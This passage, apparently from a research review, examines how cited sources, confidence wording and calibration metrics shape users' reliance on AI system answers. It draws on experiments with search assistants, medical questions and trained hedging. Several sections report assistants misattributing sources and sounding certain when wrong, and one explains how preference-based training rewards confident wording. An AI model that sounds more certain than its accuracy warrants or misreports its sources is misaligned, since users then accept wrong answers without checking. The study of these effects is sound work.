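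Listeners rated an answer with no source as highly as one attributed to an official authority. Naming a less credible source lowered the rating by 0.4 points. In the second experiment, listeners again rated answers with no source about the same as answers with a credible one (5.91 and 5.81). Similarly, in Mahr and Csibra's basketball game example, when a brother made a claim without saying how he knew, people took it for an eyewitness report. Listeners seem to assume that a smart speaker's answer comes from a good source unless the speaker names a poor one.

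The results for readers were less consistent. A missing source lowered their ratings by 0.28 points in the first experiment but by only 0.02 in the second. The analysis of the second experiment also leaves it unclear whether a missing source matters less to listeners than to readers. In the overall test, the effect of the source did not differ significantly between speech and text (p = .17), but the detailed model shows a significant difference for answers with no source (p = .006).

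Listeners were also less sensitive to errors. In the first experiment, false information lowered credibility by 0.63 points when people read it on a screen and by 0.31 points when they heard it from a speaker. In the second, the drops were 0.60 and 0.38 points. Gaiser and Utz suggest that following speech may take more mental effort, leaving less effort for judging the content.

The researchers assigned sources at random, so a credible name was as likely to appear with the advice about the wolf as with a correct answer, and the names couldn't have helped anyone identify the false results. With a real assistant, the names would help if answers from official bodies were right more often than answers from lifestyle magazines, which seems likely as long as the assistant reports both faithfully.

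In another study of spoken answers, *Drivers of Trust in Generative AI-powered Voice Assistants*, Widjaya, Bermúdez and colleagues (2023) surveyed 256 people in the UK. They found no evidence that references in a voice assistant's response raised trust or made it seem more reliable.

No experiment with assistants seems to have compared "according to X" with a bare claim, without a link, and measured whether people adopted the answer. Gaiser and Utz came closest by changing the source while keeping the text the same, but they measured credibility. O'Keefe's analysis of persuasive messages found that naming sources slightly increased agreement, but it covered human communicators. Nobody therefore knows how much of a linked source's effect comes from its name. A direct test would give people right and wrong answers with and without "according to X" and count how many of each they accept.

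### When a check is worth its cost

Low click rates don't have to mean that users are careless. Checking takes time, and it isn't worth the trouble for every answer. Let *p* be the chance, as the user sees it, that an answer is true, *L* the loss from acting on it if it is wrong, and *c* the cost of checking. A user who accepts the answer without checking faces an expected loss of (1 − p)·L. A reliable check removes that loss but costs *c*, so checking pays when

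(1 − p)·L > c

Suppose a late application would waste £100 of the charity's staff time, and finding and reading the agency's call for applications would cost £10 in staff time. The assistant gives the deadline without a source, and the charity thinks it is 80% likely to be right. The expected loss from relying on the answer is 0.2 × £100, or £20, which is more than the £10 cost of checking, so the charity looks up the call.

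If the assistant instead writes "According to the agency's call for applications, the deadline is 14 March", with no link, the charity may raise its estimate that the date is correct to 95% because it trusts the agency. The expected loss then falls to £5, less than the £10 a check would cost, so the charity puts the date in the calendar without checking.

Skipping the check is sensible if the date is 95% likely to be right. But if the assistant misreports sources as often as Seo and colleagues found, and misreported dates are rarely right by luck, the chance may be only about 75%. Accepting the date then carries an expected loss of £25, so if the charity skips a £10 check because of the attribution, it is £15 worse off on average.

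Including an excerpt from the source can make checking worthwhile again. If the answer also quotes the sentence in the call that gives the deadline, the charity may still think the date is 95% likely to be right, but reading one sentence costs perhaps 50p of staff time, well below the £5 it expects to lose if it doesn't check.

A link without an excerpt could make the charity more or less likely to check the answer, because it makes the answer both easier to check and more credible. If the link raises the charity's estimate that the answer is correct from 80% to 95%, the expected loss from not checking falls to a quarter. The link must therefore reduce the effort of checking to less than a quarter to give the charity more reason to check than a bare claim would.

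The rule assumes that a check always catches errors. A check that catches half of them is worth half as much. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants often accepted wrong answers after opening a link. A long page takes more time to read and makes the reader more likely to miss the relevant line.

The rule is also a reason for caution about click rates from experiments. Kim and colleagues paid every participant $3.75 regardless of their answers, and participants spent about a minute longer on questions when they opened a link (2.11 minutes against 1.08). They had no financial reason to check, so those who did presumably wanted to be right. People with a question about a lease or a medical problem have more to lose and may check more often, although they may also be in more of a hurry.

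### Putting the evidence where users can see it

If people don't check answers because it takes too much effort, they should catch more errors when the evidence is easier to read. An experiment with a chatbot for data analysis supports this. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) compared claims with no explanation, claims shown with the code behind them, and claims with citations that opened a small window of analytic steps and results. The citations tended to make correct claims seem more accurate, and incorrect ones less accurate, than they seemed with no explanation.

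Citations lowered the perceived accuracy of incorrect claims more than code did. The researchers attributed this to the steps and results being more accessible in the window. They found no evidence that citations did better than code for correct claims. The experiment measured perceived accuracy, so it doesn't show how many people would have acted on the claims.

People also seem to prefer checks that take little effort when they use ordinary assistants. In Ouyang and Narechania's study, students hovered over references more often than they clicked on them, and seven of the nine assistants showed a preview on hover. Users who would never open the page might therefore still read the relevant sentence if the preview included it. A preview with only the title and address gives them a reason to believe the answer without showing whether the page supports it.

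Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, told users directly which answers lacked support. In the study, 21 crowd workers saw pairs of answers to the same question, one better than the other, and said which they trusted more. They then judged each pair again with added information. Depending on the question, this was a list of supporting passages, links from each statement to a passage, or a note on how much of the topic the answer covered.

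The workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without the added information, and in 165 with it. In 69 comparisons, they switched their preference from the weaker answer to the better one, most often when each statement had its own link (27) and least often with notes on coverage (19). The workers cared about sources mainly for factual questions, and some dismissed them for matters of taste, such as which Marvel film is best.

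The improvement cannot all be credited to the sources. In the comparisons that concerned sources, the better answer came with passages, but the weaker one carried a notice that it had "no traceable origin" or lacked verifiable references. Workers could pick the better answer from the notice alone, without reading the passages. Six workers also supplied 60% of the comparisons, and everyone judged each pair twice in a row, with an obvious hint the second time. The experiment is better evidence for honest warnings than for citations. An assistant could give such a warning only if it could detect when it had no source.

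Showing more evidence can also change what people think of an assistant without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that breaks a model's answers and the underlying research papers into separate claims. It marks which claims in an answer the papers support and which relevant claims the answer leaves out. Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA used it to edit a 300-word model-written draft about missions to Mars. They also did a similar task with a simpler interface, in which clicking a sentence in the model's answer showed the matching passage from a paper.

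| Measure | Simpler interface | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (1 means the draft was left unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in own edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Participants trusted the model about half a point less with PaperTrail than with the simpler interface, but they kept as much of its draft. Those who trusted the model more also kept more of its text when they used the simpler interface (a correlation of 0.57), but not when they used PaperTrail (0.06).

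The tool may still have helped some participants catch errors, even though reliance didn't change. Both interfaces let participants read the source passages, so the study compared two ways of showing evidence and didn't test an interface without it. It measured reliance as the similarity between the original and edited drafts, so removing a false claim counted the same as removing a true one. With 26 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate change.

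The participants' comments suggest that time was the main obstacle. The researchers had asked them to aim for 20 minutes per task, and the system was slow. More than half mentioned the time limit, and one said it had made them depend on the AI more and spend less time revising and checking. Another made no edits and only asked the model a few questions to test its accuracy. Some also found the screen cluttered.

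The checking rule also leaves out the effort of fixing a problem once a user finds it. If the excerpt says 4 March, the charity only has to change the date in its draft. A NASA engineer who learns that a sentence about four unfamiliar papers has no support must work out what the papers do say and rewrite the passage. With only a few minutes left, the engineer may trust the draft less but still hand it in.

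## How stated confidence changes users' reliance, and whether it is accurate

Saying "I'm not sure" can improve users' decisions even if the assistant doesn't give them a source to open. Users may look an answer up even when the assistant expresses doubt at random.

### Doubt in answers to medical questions

In an experiment before the one on links, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested how people respond to doubt expressed at random. They asked 404 American adults eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Most participants also saw answers from "AI system A", a fictional search assistant. The researchers had taken these answers and their links from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, choosing four answers that were right and four that were wrong.

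One group saw answers that expressed no doubt. In a second group, half the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and in a third, half began with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The last group had no assistant, so for them "accepted" in the table below means they reached the same answer as the assistant by themselves. The figures are estimates from separate statistical models, so the columns don't match exactly.

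| What participants saw | Agreed with the assistant | Answered correctly | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person doubt on half | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 52.2% |
| Impersonal doubt on half | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 59.9% |
| No assistant | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 35.3% |

First-person doubt lowered agreement by 6 points and raised accuracy by 9, and both changes were statistically significant. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects in the same directions, but they were not statistically significant. The exploratory analysis in the last two columns suggests that first-person doubt cut overreliance by about 15 points without making people reject more correct answers.

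Random doubt probably had this effect because it prompted people to check, even though it didn't indicate which answers were wrong. Participants who saw first-person doubt reported using their own web search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of those that didn't. Doubt lowers the user's estimate that the answer is right, which makes checking more worthwhile.

The study's design favoured expressions of doubt in two ways. The questions were yes-or-no, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer automatically had the right one. The assistant was also wrong half the time, so people did better when they relied on it less. The group without an assistant was the most accurate and the fastest, at 1.57 minutes per question compared with 2.13 for those who saw answers that expressed no doubt.

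### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

The impersonal wording ("It's not clear") seems to have made participants warier only of the answers that included it. They accepted 52.0% of wrong answers with that wording and 67.2% of those without it, almost the same as the 67.0% among people who never saw any expression of uncertainty. The first-person wording ("I'm not sure") seems to have made participants warier of the assistant in general. They accepted 48.0% of wrong answers with that wording and only 56.4% of those without it.

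When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of participants who saw first-person wording attributed it to the system's limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal wording. The impersonal group more often attributed it to conflicting information or a hard question. A few participants thought the uncertainty was meant to protect the assistant, or "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong". Linguists describe shields, a type of hedge in human conversation, the same way.

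First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the assistant again (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.36 for impersonal doubt and 3.25 for none). The two wordings differed significantly from each other only on this measure, so the case for preferring "I'm not sure" is weaker than comparing each wording with no doubt suggests. Ratings of the assistant's trustworthiness were nearly the same with first-person doubt (3.86) as with none (3.90), so those ratings alone would not have shown the improvement in people's decisions.

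### From "maybe" to "certain"

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, isolated the effect of how an AI words its confidence by hiding the answer. Their 25 participants saw hard questions about capital cities and only the beginning of an AI agent's reply, such as "I think it's". They then chose whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up later.

| Beginning of the reply | Share who relied on it |
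|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The 92-point spread is far larger than the effect in the medical experiment, where first-person doubt lowered agreement by only 6 points. Marvin's users could judge only by the phrase, while someone who reads a full answer can also judge the content, open the links and notice how fluent the text is. The spread is therefore a better measure of how people rank these phrases than of what they will do with an assistant.

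Participants relied on plain statements such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as they relied on expressions of certainty, so an assistant that never mentions its confidence sounds confident in every answer.

In further experiments, Zhou and colleagues showed people full answers and told them after each of 50 questions whether they had made a good decision. Participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored zero for looking up the answer instead. They made good decisions 97% of the time when Marvin sounded certain only on right answers and doubtful only on wrong ones.

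Another group saw five wrong answers that sounded certain among the first 20 questions. They made good decisions in 76% of those early rounds and in only 86% of the later ones, although Marvin's wording was completely reliable by then. A third group saw five right answers that sounded doubtful. They made good decisions in 66% of the early rounds and 98% of the later ones. Overconfidence seems to do more lasting harm than excessive doubt, but this evidence is suggestive at best because it comes from one simple game with 25 people per group.

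### One phrase, many readings

People relied on "I'm fairly sure" 68% of the time on average, but Zhou and colleagues found that people varied greatly in how they treated such middling phrases, with some relying on them and others not. A phrase like this can leave one user too trusting and another too sceptical, even if the assistant uses it perfectly.

People show the same spread when they assign numbers to phrases. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, note that a reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% or 70%. They had online workers rate 10,000 hedged sentences from 0 to 100, five times each. Only about a quarter of the 50,000 ratings fell within one standard deviation of the average that careful workers gave for the same level of confidence. Carelessness explains part of this, since some workers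 gave 100 to sentences that declined to answer.

How people interpret a phrase also depends on its context. In a follow-up with the same kind of game, *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) had 50 people play with two agents that used the same moderately confident phrases, such as "I believe it's". One agent also used expressions of certainty, and the other used expressions of doubt. People relied on the moderate phrases significantly less when they came from the agent that often expressed certainty, presumably because "I believe" sounded weak by comparison. In another experiment, people relied on the same phrases about 10% more for questions that involved calculation.

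Opening an answer with "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by a small amount, 2.9%, even though the greeting has nothing to do with whether the answer is right. So a developer who measures how users interpret "probably" in one product can't assume they will interpret it the same way after a change of tone or subject.

### Measuring whether stated confidence is right

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence, compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

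ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here *n* is the number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin *m*, acc(Bₘ) is their accuracy, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. Suppose an assistant gives ten answers at three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
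| 20% | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.17, so stated confidence differs from accuracy by 17 percentage points on average. ECE doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low. This assistant is overconfident in both the top and bottom bins, but an equally underconfident one would get the same score.

Stated confidence can also be useless to users even when its ECE is perfect. The assistant above was right five times out of ten. If it had given 50% confidence to every answer, its ECE would have been zero, but the confidence levels would not have helped users tell right answers from wrong ones. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) warn of this case in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* and check that a model uses a wide range of confidence levels.

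Researchers therefore also measure discrimination. They pair every right answer with every wrong one and calculate the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. This share is called the AUC, or AUROC. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The ten answers above make 25 pairs and score 0.64, while the assistant that always gives 50% scores 0.5. Discrimination matters more than calibration when a user is deciding whether to accept an answer, because the user can learn to adjust for an assistant that is always 20 points too confident but can't use confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones if it doesn't vary with accuracy.

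### Where a confidence figure comes from

Researchers get at a model's confidence in four main ways, and the results can differ a lot for the same answer.

- **Token probabilities.** A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and gives each candidate token a probability. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". For a short answer, they can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of "true". Companies often hide these figures.
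- **Agreement between repeated answers.** Researchers ask the same question many times. If 15 of 20 further answers are compatible with 14 March, the model's confidence in that date is 75%. This works without access to the model's internals, but the repeated runs are expensive.
- **Stated numbers.** The prompt asks for a figure from 0 to 100 along with the answer.
- **Words.** Researchers convert a phrase such as "I believe" into a number, using people's ratings or a model trained on them.

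None of these directly measures whether an answer is true. A model that learned the grant deadline from last year's call may give the same outdated date 20 times out of 20, and its measured confidence would be 100%.

Stated confidence can therefore mislead users in more than one way. The internal figure may not match the model's accuracy, and the words may not match the internal figure. Even if both match, the user may take the words to mean something else.

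### How well models' words match their accuracy

In 2023, models rarely expressed doubt unless asked. Zhou and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families, and only 5% of the answers to an ordinary prompt expressed any confidence or doubt. When the prompt asked the models to express their confidence, they expressed certainty more often than doubt. Answers that sounded certain were right 53% of the time, and answers that sounded doubtful were right 32% of the time. The wording was therefore some guide to accuracy, but a user who accepted every confident answer would have been wrong almost half the time.

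Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compared how decisive a model's answers sound with the model's internal confidence rather than its accuracy. They rated each answer's decisiveness from 0 to 1, measured confidence as the share of 20 repeated answers that agreed with the original, and subtracted the gap between the two from 1 to get a score. If a model states a date without hedging but only 12 of the 20 repeats are compatible with it, the gap is 0.4 and the answer scores 0.6. They then averaged the scores with equal weight for each level of confidence, so a model that always sounds decisive gets 0.5.

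With an ordinary prompt, the GPT and Gemini models of the time scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because they never hedged. Telling them to hedge when uncertain helped only a little. The best result was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one set of questions, and GPT-4 reached 0.63. The models often hedged answers they gave consistently and failed to hedge inconsistent ones.

Tao and colleagues tested newer models and were more optimistic about such instructions. The table shows their results on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Each cell gives calibration error (lower is better), then discrimination (higher is better).

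| Model | Words, ordinary prompt | Words, told to hedge when uncertain | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 / 0.50 | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 / 0.76 | 0.34 / 0.81 | 0.29 / 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 / 0.62 | 0.20 / 0.82 | 0.49 / 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 / 0.50 | 0.43 / 0.57 | 0.68 / 0.56 |

With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5's wording did not indicate whether its answer was right. Telling it to hedge hardly helped, but its stated confidence scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Claude Sonnet 4's wording became informative when the prompt asked for hedging, but its confidence scores were uninformative. Developers therefore can't assume that a method that works for one model will work for another.

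These calibration errors may be larger than those in everyday use, because the questions were hard and a model that never hedges has a calibration error roughly equal to the share of questions it gets wrong. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5 mini's calibration error was 0.48 on SimpleQA, where it got only about 20% of questions right, and 0.25 on an easier set, where it got nearly 60% right. Discrimination doesn't necessarily improve on easier questions, and GPT-5 mini's fell to 0.54 on the easier set.

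These results also depend on how an average reader interprets each phrase. Tao and colleagues converted phrases to numbers with a model trained on averaged ratings, so a phrase they count as well calibrated may still mislead the many people who read it differently. Developers have since replaced most of the AI models tested, and *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) revisits the question Yona and colleagues asked.

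### How training can discourage doubt

Assistants may word their answers confidently partly because of how developers turn a raw language model into an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This process tends to remove any habit that raters dislike, whether or not anyone intended it.

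Zhou and colleagues found that raw models in the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the versions trained on human feedback expressed certainty more often. A publicly available reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. In the human choices used to train that reward model, doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones.

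The raters preferred plain statements to expressions of either certainty or doubt, both of which were slightly more common in the texts they rejected. This preference still produces overconfidence, because readers treat plain statements as confident. The differences were small, however, and the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways, so dislike of doubt may be only part of the reason raters rejected them.

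Developers who measure success by what users like would face the same pressure. In the medical experiment, an assistant that expressed doubt in the first person made participants more accurate but less willing to use it. One participant called the system "very non-committal".

### What models know and what users think they know

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information about a model's internal confidence fails to reach the reader. In their first experiment, participants saw questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' token probabilities.

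| Model and type of question | Discrimination, model's own confidence | Discrimination, participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal confidence figures separated right from wrong answers quite well, but the explanations conveyed little of this. For the multiple-choice questions, participants also thought the answers were more accurate than they were. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the two models tested on multiple-choice questions got only 50% to 55% of these right. People who judged by their everyday experience of assistants would have guessed too high.

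A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and was long, short or limited to that one sentence. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Participants' estimates rose with each step up in stated confidence. They also rose with length, although longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones (0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the single sentence, with moderate evidence of no real difference). A long explanation may therefore partly offset the hedge at its start.

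Steyvers and colleagues then simulated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings in which it did, such as those for "I am not sure" on answers with low internal confidence. In this subset, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Every participant had seen a mixture of matched and mismatched wording, so the benefit might be larger for people who could learn over time that the wording is reliable, as Marvin's users did.

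In the multiple-choice experiments, matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge the model's answers but didn't make their own answers more accurate. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. A participant who doubted option C still didn't know whether A, B or D was correct. Doubt is most useful to people who can look elsewhere for the answer. In the medical experiment, by contrast, participants could search the web, and rejecting "yes" left only "no".

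### Training the wording on a listener

If raters' preferences discourage models from expressing doubt, a developer can change what the training rewards. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained models to consider both whether an answer was right and whether a listener would accept it. One model wrote ten replies to each of 10,000 trivia questions. The researchers then deleted the answer from each reply, so a second model, playing the listener, had to decide from the phrasing whether to accept the reply.

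They then trained the first model to prefer outcomes in which the listener accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one. Rejecting a right answer ranked lower, and accepting a wrong one ranked lowest. A model can do well under this scheme by hedging when it is likely to be wrong and sounding authoritative when it is likely to be right. After training, one model was asked the month of the Pearl Harbor attack. It gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." and answered "December" with 100% confidence.

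The researchers also tested the result on people, leaving out questions to which they already knew the answer.

| Model | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31 | 6 | 32 | 79 |
| After training | 30 | 7 | 17 | 78 |

By these figures, overreliance fell from 76% to 41%, while underreliance rose only from 16% to 19%. This is close to the ideal, in which the stated confidence helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. But there were only five judges, and part of the gain came from replies that gave no answer. In the automated tests, the same kind of model declined to answer 25% of questions after training, up from less than 1%. It mostly declined questions that the original model tended to get wrong, which is useful, but users also lose the occasional right guess.

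Band and colleagues extended the idea to whole paragraphs, which can contain many claims of varying certainty. They first had a small model, Llama 2 7B, write several paragraphs on the same topic. Another model merged these into one paragraph and added confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. The researchers trained the small model to write such merged paragraphs directly, then trained it further using a simulated reader. The reader used each paragraph to assign a probability to every possible answer to a related question, and the small model's reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer.

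The best strategy under this reward is to convey the true odds, because exaggeration lowers the expected reward. Suppose a claim has a 60% chance of being right and there is only one alternative. If the paragraph leads the reader to put 60% on the claim, the expected reward is 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4, or about −0.67. If it leads the reader to put 90% on the claim, the expected reward drops to about −0.98, because the added penalty when the claim is wrong outweighs the gain when it is right.

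People who used the trained model's paragraphs gave much better calibrated answers, with comparable or better accuracy, than people who used paragraphs from a model trained only to be correct. The improvement carried over to biographies, which the training hadn't covered. In that test the model also made fewer false claims, partly because it made vaguer ones, which are easier to get right but may not answer the user's question.

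Tao and colleagues later tried a simpler method on a newer small model, Qwen3-8B. They measured its confidence by how often its repeated answers agreed, then trained it on sentences hedged to match. On an easier set of questions, discrimination rose from 0.50 to 0.73 and calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.28. On SimpleQA, calibration error barely changed (0.78 to 0.76), and telling the original model to hedge worked better. This kind of training can teach a model to report its confidence, but agreement between answers is a poor training target when the model is consistently wrong.

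### When doubt costs more than it saves

Expressions of doubt that don't track errors can make people reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. This was clearest in the medical experiment, in the group that saw doubt worded impersonally. People in that group accepted 94.8% of right answers that expressed no doubt and 83.1% of right answers that did, a drop of about 12 points. For wrong answers, the drop was 15 points.

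The cost grows as assistants improve. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right, *d*ᵣ the share of right answers that carry doubt, and *d*w the share of wrong ones. If doubt makes users reject the same extra proportion of answers whether right or wrong, the number of right answers lost for each wrong one avoided is

p·dᵣ / ((1 − p)·dw)

If an assistant expresses doubt at random, users who reject the doubted answers will reject one right answer for every wrong one when half the answers are right, and nine for every wrong one when 90% are right. For them to reject only as many right answers as wrong ones at 90% accuracy, the assistant would have to be nine times as likely to express doubt about a wrong answer as about a right one.

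LACIE suggests that training can come close to this. If its effects on acceptance held for an assistant that is right 90% of the time, users would reject about 2.4 more right answers and about 3.5 more wrong ones out of every 100 answers. The 2.4 figure is based on a single extra rejection in the human test, so the true number could easily be several times larger.

Even doubt expressed at random may be useful if missing a deadline would harm the charity much more than making nine phone calls to the agency, provided the charity actually calls. But after hearing the same date nine times, it may not call a tenth time. The medical experiment included only eight questions in one sitting, so it can't show whether people keep checking after months of seeing "I'm not sure".

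## Experiments that test sources and confidence together

A developer deciding whether to add sources or expressions of doubt to an assistant's answers needs to know how each affects similar users. Most experiments have tested only one. Since 2024, a few have tested both on comparable groups, but most of these asked people to rate answers, not to decide whether to use them.

### An early comparison

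In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Dugan and colleagues (2024) showed 104 employees of a large technology company an answer about which films Beyoncé had starred in and with whom. About half of the answer was wrong. The researchers showed a Wikipedia paragraph with the answer and asked participants to treat the paragraph as accurate.

Participants then saw the same answer with different markings. Six versions used colours or numbers to show factuality scores, which estimate how well each word or phrase matches the source. Two other versions used reference numbers or highlighting to show which parts of the paragraph the answer came from.

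| Version | Trust in the system (1 to 7) | Ease of judging accuracy (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No markings | 2.63 | 4.29 |
| Factuality scores (six versions) | 3.21 to 3.62 | 4.32 to 4.88 |
| Reference numbers | 3.40 | 3.81 |
| Highlighted source | 3.23 | 3.81 |

Both ways of marking the source raised trust but made the answer feel harder to check. Some participants found the markings overwhelming. Trust rose even though the reference numbers led to sentences that contradicted the answer. For example, the answer dated *The Fighting Temptations* to 2002 but cited a sentence that gave 2003.

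Participants didn't necessarily believe the errors. Most (87 of 104) had rated the unmarked answer's accuracy as middling or low, so they may have been crediting the system for showing its evidence. Everyone also saw the unmarked version first, so ratings might have changed on a second look anyway.

Łajewska, Spina and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking*, had 160 crowd workers rate answers that could come with a source, a confidence level and a note on the answer's limitations. The researchers deliberately made some of these additions faulty, using sources that didn't support the answer, wrong confidence scores or irrelevant limitations. Workers found answers with faulty additions less useful. They could tell when the system's confidence differed from their own, but they didn't detect the irrelevant limitations, so users might not notice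 when an assistant gives a bad reason for doubting its answer.

### References and highlighting in AI search

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment in spring 2024 with 4,927 American adults. Participants rated nine answers from Google's AI search feature on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. One group saw plain answers, another saw them with clickable references, a third with coloured highlighting, and a fourth as ordinary search results. Li and Aral measured trust by averaging five ratings from 1 to 7, for accuracy, believability, lack of bias, completeness and trustworthiness.

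| Compared with a plain AI answer | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| With references | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| With coloured highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Presented as ordinary search | +0.04 | +0.14 |

References raised trust and highlighting lowered it, but even the largest change was only about 3% of the scale's range.

Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust even when they are invented or broken. Answers with an invalid reference scored only 0.02 points lower than answers with valid ones, a difference well within chance. But they made each invalid reference list by replacing only one link, using a broken address for five of the seven questions they compared and an irrelevant page for the other two. The result shows that people tend not to react to one bad link, but not that a wholly invented list would raise trust. When Ding and colleagues replaced all of an answer's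 citations with random ones, trust was lower than with valid citations.

The answer about inflation is better evidence that references can raise trust when they shouldn't. The question was about government policy to fight inflation, but the answer included ways to fight deflation, such as cutting taxes and increasing government spending, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". References significantly raised trust in only three answers, including this one.

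Li and Aral told participants that green highlighting meant Google had found similar content and orange meant it had found different content or none. The colours therefore showed whether other sources agreed with the answer, although Li and Aral describe them as showing the AI's confidence. The experiment didn't test phrases like "I'm fairly sure".

Li and Aral also report that highlighting reduces trust whether it shows high or low confidence. However, every highlighted answer had some orange, which marked low confidence, and only some also had green, which marked high confidence. Participants trusted the orange-only answers 0.34 points less than those with both colours. If about half the answers were orange-only, they account for nearly all of the average fall of 0.16 points among participants who saw highlighting, and answers with both colours were trusted about as much as answers without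 highlighting. Showing which statements had support may have offset the warnings about the others.

People who saw highlighting spent about five seconds less on each answer than people who saw plain text, although a warning should ideally make readers read more carefully. The researchers had removed the links from highlighted answers, so readers who doubted a statement could not click through to check it.

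### Confidence labels assigned at random

Warren and colleagues followed their survey of 1,000 users with an experiment on 5,151 American adults in June 2025. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering one of three questions: how to care for a snake plant, how fast a block accelerates when pushed, or what dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug, a patient should take. Some people saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. The wrong answers recommended watering the plant every day, gave the acceleration as 8 metres per second squared instead of 2, and put the starting dose at 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

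| Condition | What appeared with the answer |
|---|---|
| No indicator | Nothing |
| Confidence label | A "high" or "low" confidence label |
| Confidence percentage | 85% or 30% |
| Confidence bubble | The high or low label in its own chat bubble |
| Source label | Icons for sources |
| Sources and confidence wording | Source icons, plus wording that expressed agreement or doubt |

The researchers assigned high and low confidence at random, so the wrong dose was as likely as the right one to appear with "85%". Participants rated high-confidence answers as more accurate than low-confidence ones (3.77 against 3.62 on a five-point scale). The labels had about the same effect on right and wrong answers. In these groups, right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so a random label affected the ratings as much as the answer's correctness did.

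Confidence labels that matched accuracy would probably have widened the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers. If the two effects add up, right answers marked high would score about 0.3 points above wrong answers marked low, twice the overall gap. That is still a small difference on a five-point scale, and the experiment didn't measure whether it would change anyone's decisions.

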